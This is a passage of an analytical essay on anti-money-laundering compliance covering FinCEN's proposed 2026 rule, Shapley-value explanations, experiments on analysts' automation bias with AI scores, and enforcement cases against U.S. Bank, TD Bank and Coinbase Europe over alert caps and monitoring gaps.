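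Banking regulators acting under FinCEN's authority would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice and consider its views before taking significant supervisory action over a bank's programme.

Under the effectiveness standard, a programme is effective if the bank has designed it reasonably and runs it as designed. The standard does not measure how many launderers the bank catches. In 2020 FinCEN considered a definition that also required programmes to give authorities highly useful information. The 2026 definition leaves out this requirement, although FinCEN's director would take such information into account when deciding whether to act against a bank.

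FinCEN tries to rule out programmes that exist only on paper. If a bank's own tests showed that a new type of customer was high risk and the bank went on treating those customers as low risk, its programme would not count as reasonably designed. This safeguard is useful, but it works only if the bank runs the test and notices the problem. The law firm Orrick doubts that the change is as large as the language suggests. Its *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes a move towards measurable effectiveness but no change in the essential structure of these programmes. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that much would depend on how supervisors apply the rule.

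The proposal is stronger on the named officer than on the officer's superiors. FinCEN wants the officer to have decision-making power over the programme, enough standing in the organisation, and adequate staff and technology. But the current proposal would let either the board or senior management approve the programme, whereas FinCEN's 2024 proposal, since withdrawn, would have required the board to approve and oversee it.

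FinCEN encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI but requires neither. A bank that experiments responsibly would not face a greater risk of serious action solely because the technology is new. FinCEN's director would also count a bank's effective use of AI in its favour if that use produced demonstrable results.

FinCEN shares some of the industry's concerns that the existing general guidance on model risk is too burdensome and poorly suited to illicit finance. The criticism may be fair for some of the paperwork, but validation is one of the few ways a bank can find out whether a model works. If supervisors require less process, they should ask for more evidence of results, but the proposal contains no numerical test that would provide it.

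Comments on the proposal closed on 9 June. Gonzalez, Kleiner and Tsao (2026), in *AI And AML*, call it the most significant overhaul of anti-money laundering regulation in a generation. The proposal was not yet final on 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), an announcement for a sponsored webinar, offered banks advice on preparing for a final rule. It still appears to have been pending on 30 November, when Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) advised compliance officers to distinguish binding requirements from proposed changes. FinCEN was still enforcing the existing rules in August, when it imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services (*AML Compliance Failures*, 2026).

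European supervisors have put more weight on explanation, at least in some public remarks. In *Stronger cooperation on EU level has no alternative in money laundering fight*, Ante Žigman (2026), who heads Croatia's financial services supervisor, suggests that explainability may be the hardest demand on AI in this field. The questions about individual alerts that the Commerzbank manager described are further evidence of this emphasis. A bank cannot answer them with good overall results, because a model may catch 97% of deserving cases without anyone being able to explain a particular score. Conversely, the €10,000 cash rule is easy to explain, however many launderers it misses.

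### Harm that comes before the test

Critics point out that accountability acts after the harm is done. Suppose a triage model starts closing 60 alerts a month that deserve investigation. Under the reopening rule described earlier, each sample of 300 has about a 58% chance of revealing the problem. With monthly samples, the bank would take 1.7 months on average to find the problem and would miss about 100 cases in that time. With quarterly samples, it would take more than five months and miss over 300. The bank can reopen those alerts, but much of the money will be gone by then.

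Supporters can reply that some of the limits on the system work in advance. If the model may not close trafficking alerts at all, the bank does not have to wait for a failed test to protect those cases. A weaker reply is that analysts also act late, because the bank has accepted the café's cash before anyone reads the alert. This is true of a single deposit, but launderers often use an account for months, and an analyst who spots one in the first week can stop most of the laundering that would follow.

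The more serious problem is that undetected laundering leaves no result to test. Suppose two banks with 10,000 customers each raise 400 alerts a month and find 40 customers who deserve investigation. If 50 customers deserved it at the first bank and 200 at the second, the first bank's system caught 80% of them and the second's only 20%. Executives at both banks see the same alert count, case count and 10% precision, so both could honestly report that nothing looks wrong.

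Below-the-line sampling can distinguish the two banks. If analysts investigated a random 500 of the 9,600 customers without alerts, they would expect to find about eight missed cases at the worse bank and probably none or one at the better one. But the executive who orders this sample pays for it out of her own budget, and the most likely result is bad news about her own system. If she never orders it, the missed launderers may be discovered only after she has changed jobs, or never. Supervisors therefore need to require the sample and set its minimum size, because personal consequences deter an executive only if she expects someone to discover the missed cases.

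Checking the sample also depends on reviewers, whom this approach was supposed to rely on less. If they fail to recognise the missed cases, the executive will certify a figure that is too low.

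## Can reviewers see enough to correct the model?

A reviewer may miss a laundering case through carelessness or because they had too little information. The bank decides whether reviewers see only the payments, the payments and the model's score, or also the reasons for the score. Paying reviewers to read every alert gives the bank a real check on the model only if this information helps them notice when the model is wrong, rather than mostly leading them to agree with it.

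### What each role sees

The Dutch Banking Association suggests giving people in different roles different information. A global explanation describes which inputs most affect the model's scores across all customers, while a local explanation lists the inputs that most affected one score. The last column of the table is an inference, because the white paper lists only what people should see.

| Role | What they should see | What they still miss |
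| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts | A general description of the model, detailed local explanations, work instructions | Customers without alerts; alerts that a triage model closed |
| Risk owners and model owners | A detailed description of what the model does, global and local explanations, monitoring results | Most customers' files |
| Compliance staff | The same description, global explanations, monitoring results, an analysis of coverage and remaining risk | The reasons for individual scores |
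| Developers, validators and supervisors | Technical documentation, global and local explanations, monitoring results, information on the production code | What customers told the analyst, unless it is in the case notes |

A global explanation could show compliance staff that cash matters most to the model, but it would not show them that the driving instructor got a high score because a deposit machine takes only a limited number of notes. The list is not meant to be complete, though, and a bank could easily show its compliance staff a few dozen local explanations before asking them to approve a model.

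Nobody in the table sees which customers should have been investigated but never got an alert, such as the ten that the bank with 10,000 customers missed. If the model scores everyone, a developer can look up the score of any customer without an alert, but cannot tell which ten to look up.

A full explanation of one model may not account for what happened to a customer, because a rule may have excluded the customer's payments before any model could score them. The Dutch Banking Association therefore wants banks to document how their rules and models work together. It also wants model owners to be able to explain why the system did not raise an alert in a particular case, so that auditors can check. This is harder than explaining an alert, because the usual method of explanation reveals little when a score is low.

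### How Shapley values divide a score

That method uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it, taken from game theory. In a bank's model, the payoff is the score and the players are the features.

A simple example is a model with two features, unusual cash and foreign transfers. A customer with neither scores 0.10. Unusual cash alone gives 0.50, foreign transfers alone give 0.20, and both together give 0.90. A customer with both therefore scores 0.80 higher than one with neither, and we want to know how much of that difference is due to each feature.

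The answer depends on which feature we add first. If we add cash first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.50, or by 0.40. If we add it after the transfers, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.90, or by 0.70. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

$$\text{cash} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 + 0.70) = 0.55$$

$$\text{transfers} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.40) = 0.25$$

The two values add up to 0.80, the whole rise. For a model with *n* features, the general formula for feature *i* is

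$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model has only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With 100 features there are $2^{99}$ such groups, so software packages such as SHAP use shortcuts.

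An analyst who sees "cash 0.55, transfers 0.25" cannot tell that more than a third of the rise in the score comes from cash and foreign transfers occurring together, which is what an investigator would most like to know. Cash alone adds 0.40 and foreign transfers alone add 0.10, which would bring the score to only 0.60. The combination adds the other 0.30, and the Shapley method splits it equally between the two features.

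The values also depend on a comparison that the analyst may not know about. To calculate a score "without" cash, the software has to replace the customer's cash deposits with other values, usually the deposits of other customers. A €12,000 deposit adds little to the score if those customers are cafés and a lot if they are pensioners.

### Why a well-explained score can still be wrong

Shapley values describe the model's arithmetic and add no evidence about the customer. The driving instructor's Shapley values would be the same whether or not the €35,000 was explained, although the bank should report the case only if it was unexplained. If analysts used to report too many self-employed people and the model learned from those reports, the explanation will highlight the cash deposits without showing that the labels were bad.

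The two-feature model also shows why a missed case is hard to explain. Someone who launders money through fake invoices has neither unusual cash nor foreign transfers, so the score is 0.10 and both Shapley values are zero. An auditor who asks why there was no alert learns only that neither feature changed the score.

Local explanations can still help people find some kinds of faults. If a data feed counts every deposit twice, the instructor's explanation might show €94,000 in cash, and an analyst who checks the account records will see only €47,000. Developers can also build a model so that a rise in a given feature never lowers the score, a property the Dutch Banking Association mentions. This makes explanations easier to check, because more cash can then never count in the customer's favour.

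### What banks and supervisors wanted in 2021 and 2022

Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed 21 people at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. They asked about ten kinds of information an explanation could include, from the reasons for a particular outcome to the names of the people accountable for the system. For anti-money laundering, the supervisors considered all ten relevant. One bank thought supervisors needed only four, which did not include the reasons for a particular outcome. Another bank agreed with the supervisors on nine and partly on the tenth. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that the bank staff may have understood the law differently from the supervisors, so the real disagreement may be smaller.

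At one of these banks, investigators received SHAP output with each alert. At another, analysts saw the most relevant features but generally did not judge the quality of the model's output, which was the job of separate quality-assurance analysts. This division of labour is sensible, but it meant that the analysts who received these explanations were not expected to correct the model.

The European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied also tested closing alerts automatically. A data scientist there said the model was meant to be completely invisible to investigators, although they had often asked to understand it better. Another data scientist worried that the team might be unable to explain fully why the model closed some alerts and not others. In the ranking test, where staff could see the scores, one coordinator did not know what they meant. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either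 hiding the score from investigators or giving them a more informative explanation.

These two studies are several years old and record what people said they needed. Finding out whether explanations improve decisions requires comparing decisions made with and without them.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

The two experiments closest to anti-money laundering review concern card fraud at an online retailer. Researchers from Feedzai, a detection-software company, took part in both. The company had little to gain from showing that explanations do not work, so the disappointing results are more credible.

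*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts accepted or declined real past payments that the retailer's model had been unsure about. Half of the payments were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data (200 payments), then also the model's score (another 200), and finally the score with an explanation (300 for each of three methods). The methods were SHAP; LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case; and TreeInterpreter, which follows the case through the model's decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most important features.

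*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts but made it more realistic. It used the actual fraud rate among such payments, 15%, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. It also increased each condition to 500 payments and added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

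| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Fraud caught, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 60 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 43–50 s | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 58–67 s |
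| Data, score and random features | – | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s |

In both experiments, the score made analysts faster, but the explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. In the second experiment, analysts did about as well with fake explanations as with real ones. They rated the fake ones much lower, but their decisions hardly changed. Real explanations made analysts more confident without making them right more often. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27–36% with explanations.

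Reviewers caught 49% of the fraud when they saw only the model's score, and about 39% when they also saw explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, and the difference is not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a bank that uses explanations to catch more launderers may catch fewer.

(Accuracy is a poor measure here too, because in 2022 an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more than in any of the conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the revenue lost through wrong decisions. This was between 9% and 12% in every condition, and explanations did not significantly reduce it.)

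Showing analysts the score lowered their accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost six points in the second. The different fraud rates alone don't explain this. If we apply the second experiment's rates of catching fraud and wrongly declining honest payments to a sample that is half fraudulent, showing the score still raises accuracy, from about 65% to 69%. Analysts may behave differently when half of the payments they see are fraudulent. The first result could also be chance, since its p-value is 0.08 and each of the two conditions had only 200 payments. In both experiments, the analysts saw the conditions in the same order, so practice and boredom may also have affected the results.

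Findings about explanations in fraud review may not apply to laundering, because the work is different. A fraud analyst has about a minute to approve or decline a payment, whereas an analyst with a laundering alert may take 45 minutes and ask the customer for documents. In a long investigation, an explanation that points to the right account could save a lot of searching, or it could make no difference because the analyst would have read the whole file anyway. A bank that says explanations help its analysts catch launderers should be able to produce its own test of that claim.

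### Newer tests of explanations

Researchers have since tried to make explanations easier to read. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) compared lists of features with explanations that trace the path of the money. The 24 anti-money laundering professionals in the study rated the paths higher on every measure. The paper reports very strong statistical evidence for all the measures, although its table gives weaker figures for two of them. The ratings show that investigators liked the paths, but not necessarily that the paths helped them, since the fraud analysts also felt surer with explanations that did not help.

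Analysts in the money-mule trial reported in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* found charts of Shapley values slow to interpret. They preferred short texts written by a language model, such as a note that incoming money had suddenly spiked compared with the account's longer history. They said the texts helped them form a first idea of the case more quickly, but the trial did not test whether that idea was right.

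Controlled tests of written explanations on other tasks are discouraging. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used census and student data and found that neutrally worded explanations made people follow the AI's prediction more often but did not significantly affect their accuracy.

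There still seems to be no published experiment on whether explanations help analysts decide laundering alerts correctly.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides a good recent measurement from IT security. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. He randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. The control group worked without the AI. The second group saw the AI's verdict on each email with a short reason. The third received the emails in the order the AI had chosen, without knowing that an AI was involved.

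The AI had made no mistakes on the emails in Bono's collection, so he planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email with a false AI verdict that it was harmless and a plausible reason for that verdict. Of the analysts who saw the false verdict, 46% (about 26 of 56) let the email through, compared with 17% (about 9 of 52) of the control group.

Each queue also contained a harmless email with a false verdict of "malicious". Of the analysts who saw the verdict, 54% got the email wrong, compared with 48% of the control group, and the difference is not significant. The analysts seem to have checked the AI's verdict when it called an email malicious but accepted it when it called one harmless. For laundering alerts, this pattern is more dangerous than the reverse, because an analyst who wrongly accepts that an alert is harmless closes the case.

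The analysts had reason to accept the reassurances, because Bono had told them that 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The triage model in the earlier example is correct on 99.75% of the alerts it would close, so a bank's analysts would have even more reason to trust it.

Bono concludes that the AI should close emails it considers harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it anyway. This is only partly convincing, because the analysts who saw the false verdict still caught 54% of the planted emails, and automatic closure would have caught none. But without the AI's verdicts, the control group wrongly called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% in the group that saw them.

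If the same rates applied to the 6,000 low-scoring alerts in the triage example, 15 of which deserve a report, analysts who saw the low scores would catch about eight of the 15 and escalate about 840 innocent customers. Analysts who did not see the scores would catch about twelve and escalate about 2,100 innocent customers. The real rates for laundering will be different, but a bank should expect some trade-off of this kind.

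### Rare cases and long queues

People also tend to miss something more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Searching an image is very different from reading a customer's file, so the effect may be smaller or larger in a bank.

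The two fraud experiments do not show the effect. The analysts working from the payment data alone missed 64% of the fraud when half of the payments were fraudulent, and 51% when 15% were. But the experiments differed in other ways, and fraud is not rare at 15%.

In the triage example, about one in eight of the alerts that analysts read deserves a report, compared with one in 400 of the closed alerts that reviewers sample at random. If the low-prevalence effect applies to bank files, it will be strongest among these reviewers, who are supposed to find what the model missed.

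Decision fatigue means that people make worse decisions after a long run of them. In the most famous study, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Critics have pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who rarely succeed, tended to come last in a session, so much of the drop may reflect the order of the cases.

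A bank could look for fatigue in its own records by comparing how many alerts analysts escalate in the morning and in the afternoon. It would have to assign alerts in random order, because if coordinators assign the most suspicious ones first, escalations will fall during the day even if nobody is tired. Critics found the same problem in the parole study.

In *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025) propose a cycle in which false alerts exhaust analysts and wear down their trust in the system. Clear explanations, and feedback that developers act on, then restore that trust. This is plausible, but they built their framework from a review of publications from 2020 to 2025 and did not measure any of these effects.

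Some of the support Diaz and colleagues cite is weak. The analysts' comments they discuss come from another researcher's work on security analysts. Their figure of 60% less manual work after alerts at IDB Bank in New York comes from NICE Actimize, whose software the bank was using. They also say Santander was fined in Norway in 2019 despite having an AI system, but the bank only began to introduce that system in 2020. Most usefully, they found few studies of how anti-money laundering analysts work with AI in practice.

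### Hiding the score at first

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have the analyst read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the model's score and explanation. The analyst may then change the decision. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one much like this. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance on the AI, although people liked them less.

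The fraud experiments do not settle whether this would work in a bank, because analysts were more accurate without the score in one and with it in the other. Bono provides some evidence that hiding a verdict would slow reviewers only slightly. Seeing the AI's verdicts and reasons accounted for only 13–22% of the product's productivity gain, and the rest came from not reading the emails that the AI classified as harmless.

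Only the analyst on the case needs to work without the score. Coordinators can still use it to rank alerts. When one coordinator at the European bank heard that an update might remove the scores, they replied, "Don't take it away". But if coordinators hand out alerts strictly from highest to lowest score, analysts can guess the score from an alert's place in the queue. Shuffling each day's batch would prevent this.

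Hiding the score achieves less when the model raises the alerts, because the analyst can infer from an alert that the score was above the threshold. The bank could still tell the analyst which behaviour to look at, such as the cash deposits in March, and withhold the score until later.

This method also gives the bank two decisions on every alert, one from before the analyst sees the score and one from after, which it can use to check whether the score helps. If analysts changed 30 of 200 decisions after seeing the score, and full investigations showed that 20 of the changes were right, the score was helping. If only ten were right, the bank would do better to keep the score hidden.

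### Planting test cases

For years, airport X-ray machines have inserted fictional weapons into images of real bags, and screeners then learn whether they spotted them. A bank can similarly plant invented alerts in an analyst's queue. These test whether the analyst recognises laundering in an alert, whereas the cases that the accountable executive orders test whether the system raises an alert.

Invented laundering cases are especially useful in samples of closed alerts, because they show what share of missed cases a quick review catches. Suppose the bank adds 15 such cases to each monthly sample of 300, and reviewers recognise ten. Each real missed case they find, which would normally represent 20 among the closed alerts, then represents about 30.

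Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable figure because the margin of error is about 24 percentage points. After six months the bank would have 90 cases and a margin of about 10 points. At 45 minutes each, the 15 planted cases would take about 11 hours a month, compared with 225 hours for the sample itself.

Planting suspicious cases would also raise their share from one in 400 to about one in 20, which may keep reviewers more alert. The bank should therefore plant cases all the time. If it plants them only during a test, reviewers may do better in the test than in an ordinary month.

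Some of the planted cases should have a misleadingly low score and a plausible explanation, as Bono's emails did. If reviewers recognise 80% of the cases shown without a score but only 50% of those shown with a low one, the difference is a measure of their automation bias and a good reason for the bank to hide the score.

The invented cases have to be convincing, because analysts will soon realise that a customer with no press coverage, no branch and no history before last month is fake. Analysts also cannot telephone an invented customer, so someone has to play the customer or supply the documents. The bank must remove every invented case before it reaches the financial intelligence unit.

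### Recording disagreements

Analysts could also record why they disagree with the model. When the senior analyst closed the instructor's alert, she could have chosen "legitimate source of cash" from a list and added a sentence about the deposit machine. If analysts mention that machine in 40 closures in a month, developers know what to fix. Without a list, developers would have to find the pattern in thousands of free-text notes.

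There seems to be no test of whether this improves decisions on alerts, and a careless design could make them worse. If analysts have to give reasons only when they disagree, agreeing is quicker, so someone with twelve alerts to finish has an incentive to agree. The bank should ask for a short reason either way.

The fraud analysts in the second experiment suggested also using such records to show how the highlighted features compared with past decisions. A bank could tell an analyst that colleagues had closed 46 of the last 50 alerts flagged for the same main reason, mostly because the money was inherited. But an analyst who reads that first will probably be inclined to close the new one too, so the bank should also withhold this information until after the first judgement.

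Reviewing alerts does not show analysts which suspicious customers the model missed. But when a cashier or the police report a customer whom the system did not flag, the investigator can look up the customer's score, if there was one, and record what made the customer suspicious. Developers can then check whether the model has a feature for it.

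## Do banks give reviewers enough staff and authority?

An investigator can report that a model has no feature for detecting a money-laundering scheme, but someone else has to fund the feature and the analysts who review the extra alerts. Enforcement cases are the best public evidence of what happens when no one funds them, because prosecutors and supervisors can obtain internal emails and minutes that banks don't publish. This section examines the cases against U.S. Bank (2018), TD Bank (2024) and the crypto exchange Coinbase Europe (2025). All three firms monitored their customers mainly with rules, so the cases are only indirect evidence about machine-learning models.

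### Alert numbers set by staffing

In 2004, U.S. Bank began using a monitoring program called SearchSpace, part of which scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. In a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank admitted that it set this scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, as the vendor recommended, instead of every alert above a chosen level of risk. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing.

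A quota like this can raise the alert threshold without anyone deciding to raise it. If 500 of a bank's 100,000 monthly transactions score above the level it considers risky, a quota of 500 covers all of them. If the bank doubles in size, 1,000 transactions score above that level and the quota covers only half.

U.S. Bank also capped the number of alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most. For some wire transfer rules, it used an unwritten "triage" process to choose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers (some may be duplicates) triggered wire alerts, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

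The people who ran the system knew that these limits were due to staffing, and this was recorded in internal documents as early as 2005. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In December 2009 its anti-money laundering officer wrote to his superior, the chief compliance officer, that suspicious activity reports were on course to be 47% higher than in 2007 and police inquiries 123% higher, while staff had grown by 15.6%. He asked for a meeting to discuss hiring and got no answer. He asked again in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

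His memo also contained the results of below-the-line sampling. Of 47 cases that had fallen just short of the threshold, 17 (36%) led to a report. (The statement of facts gives 26%, apparently by mistake.) In November 2011 the employee in charge of these tests told the officer that between 30% and 80% of the sampled alerts had led to reports, depending on the rule. The committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had nobody to read the extra alerts.

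In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. According to the minutes, it did so because most of the suspicious customers below the threshold would eventually rise above it. The employee who made this argument had admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers did rise above the threshold. The real reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank was not going to investigate. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because he knew that the OCC could ask to see the minutes.

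U.S. Bank ended the sampling because it was working. The bank later had to re-examine six months of transactions without the caps and with some other gaps closed. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports, covering transactions worth $719 million.

Finding these cases at the time would have taken roughly 19 to 47 full-time analysts. The review produced about 4,000 extra alerts for each month it covered, which would have occupied about 19 analysts at 45 minutes per alert. The Bank Policy Institute's figure of 21.41 hours per report gives about 47. If each analyst cost $150,000, 47 would have cost about $7 million a year. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) puts the combined penalties at $613 million. By then the bank had also spent more than $200 million on improvements, and it employed 228 people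 whose work included investigating alerts.

Soon after U.S. Bank's settlement, a senior TD Bank executive, who became its compliance officer the following year, assured colleagues that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, tested below its thresholds. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD Bank admitted as part of its guilty plea, TD had effectively stopped such tests by the beginning of 2018 because of competing priorities and limited resources. From 2018 to 2022, it tested one of its roughly 40 rules.

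### Transactions outside monitoring

Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank left 92% of its transactions out of its monitoring system, so they generated no alerts that could be checked later. These transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. They included domestic ACH transfers (electronic payments between US banks, such as wages and bills), most cheques, and transfers between accounts at TD. Most of this money was presumably legitimate, but nobody had reviewed since 2008 whether it still made sense to exclude these payments.

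In 2012 employees proposed monitoring rules for domestic ACH transfers, but an executive rejected them. Another employee raised the lack of ACH and cheque monitoring in 2019 and again in 2020, without success. From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no rules and removed at least nine.

TD's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, shows that a bank can include a payment type in its monitoring system without monitoring it effectively. In August 2020, TD added Zelle payments to two existing rules, which flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD's customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so a customer using only Zelle could trigger the rules only by sending more than 90% of that limit within five days. Employees pointed this out and asked for rules that fitted the product. Their superiors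 put the project on hold in late 2021, a few months after executives had told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

The most expensive monitoring gap may also have been the easiest to close. In about 2011, TD switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. During that time, a criminal group posing as jewellery wholesalers deposited more than $122 million in cash into one account. The deposits triggered no automated alerts, but one of the old rules would have raised about 161.

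Budget limits explain much of this. TD's senior executives expected every department to keep its budget level from year to year, which they called a "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26%. The chief anti-money laundering officer, who controlled the budget and all hiring, could have funded the missing rules or asked the board for more money. Instead, he and the US compliance officer both listed working within the flat budget as an achievement in their self-assessments.

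U.S. Bank had a smaller gap of the same kind. From 2009 it offered Western Union transfers to non-customers, although managers knew that the monitoring system would not cover them. In 2012 non-customers made about half of the 1.1 million Western Union transfers at its branches.

TD Bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion, the ABA Banking Journal reported. That included a record $1.3 billion to FinCEN, which found that TD had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

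### Coding faults

The gaps in Coinbase Europe's monitoring were unintentional. The company let a US sister company, Coinbase Inc., run the monitoring system, which had 21 rules. Five of them compared the blockchain addresses in a transaction with lists of addresses linked to crimes such as ransomware and drug dealing. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) describes three configuration faults that made these rules miss some matches. As a result, the system did not fully check 30,442,437 transactions between April 2021 and April 2022. These were worth about €176 billion and made up about 31% of the company's transactions in that period.

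The Block's *Central Bank of Ireland fines Coinbase Europe $25 million* (2025) reports that Coinbase said it fixed the errors within two to three weeks of discovering them. That is correct, but the errors dated from October 2020. Coinbase Inc. found the first after ten months. An outside reviewer found the other two after 17 months, during a validation of the system, which is a good argument for independent validation.

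Coinbase Inc. repaired the rules faster than it reviewed the transactions they flagged. By August 2022 it had run the transactions through the corrected rules and found 184,790 that needed a closer look. It did not begin reviewing them until May 2023 and finished in March 2025. The company eventually filed 2,708 reports, some of them more than three years after the transaction.

The reported transactions were worth just over €13 million, a tiny share of the €176 billion, so the headline figure is a poor measure of how much laundering the rules missed. The failure could still have caused harm, because some of the reports concerned suspected child sexual abuse material, where small payments can matter a great deal.

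Coinbase Europe was legally responsible for this monitoring but did not know that it had failed. Its sister company, Coinbase Inc., knew of the first fault in August 2021 but did not give it a specific account of the problem until February 2023, in a document attached to an unrelated request. Coinbase Europe asked no questions at that point. Its senior managers understood the problem by May but did not tell their board until October or the Central Bank until November. The Central Bank treated the late notification as an aggravating factor and fined the company €21.5 million, after a settlement discount.

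### Backlogs

Coinbase Europe had meanwhile told the Central Bank about a different problem, a backlog of alerts from a surge in business. Its managers reported on this backlog for months, and on 19 October 2023 they told the board that they had filed all the overdue reports. Eight days later the board learned about the 30 million transactions. Counting the backlog doesn't reveal a broken rule, because a broken rule produces no alerts and so makes the backlog smaller.

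FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives the most detailed account of a backlog at TD Bank. TD admits only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admits nor denies the rest of the order. In 2018 TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and analysts handled fewer than 60% of alerts within the bank's time limits. The head of the investigations unit had reported in 2016 that it was more than a dozen people short, but had recommended waiting to hire. When a senior executive expressed concern in 2019, the chief anti-money laundering officer's reply included looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

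TD cleared this queue in 2020 with more permanent staff, overtime and contractors, whose work some employees considered shoddy. By then the investigations had created another queue, of requests to close accounts. Analysts can make such a request when they find a customer suspicious, and for much of the period one employee handled thousands of them a year. Closing an account took nearly four months on average. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whom the bank had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts. If a triage model lets analysts find more suspicious customers, the bank will also need more people to deal with them.

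Deadlines can similarly weaken the review of a single case. In 2011 U.S. Bank's system raised an alert on an account linked to the family of Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a jury later convicted of racketeering and money laundering. The analyst found unexplained cash withdrawals and sent questions to the branch, where an employee was reluctant to contact such a valuable customer. The analyst then tried another department and, with a 30-day deadline approaching, closed the alert before receiving an answer, which did not explain the withdrawals when it arrived.

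In this case, the system flagged the account and the analyst asked sensible questions, but the analyst had no power to make a colleague in sales answer them. This weakens the argument for having an analyst decide every alert. An analyst in that position should be able to keep the alert open or escalate it if nobody answers.

### Warnings that went nowhere

At U.S. Bank, some managers ignored warnings about the alert caps and hid the caps. An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned officials against basing the level of monitoring on the number of staff. The bank gave the OCC documents that contained monthly alert targets but did not disclose that staffing had determined them, even when the OCC asked how it managed alerts. In 2013 two newly hired officers prepared a presentation for the chief executive that identified the caps as a risk. The chief compliance officer removed the references to the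 caps and added good news.

Changing the settings did not help much either. One of the new officers ordered an end to the quota on the scoring tool. In February 2013 staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, as before. The new settings would have looked ordinary to an auditor, who would have had to ask how staff chose the thresholds to discover the quota.

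Independent validation might have uncovered this, and the OCC had recommended it in 2008. But as late as 2013, the employee who managed the system wrote the validation himself. He asked a colleague to sign that he had reviewed it, and assured the colleague that signing didn't mean vouching for anything. The employee thought a proper validation would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and that the bank didn't need to pay for one until someone forced it to.

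In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for allegedly failing to prevent the violations. According to Banking Dive, FinCEN's director said subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised". Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020) describes this as the first time FinCEN had punished a bank compliance officer for such a failure.

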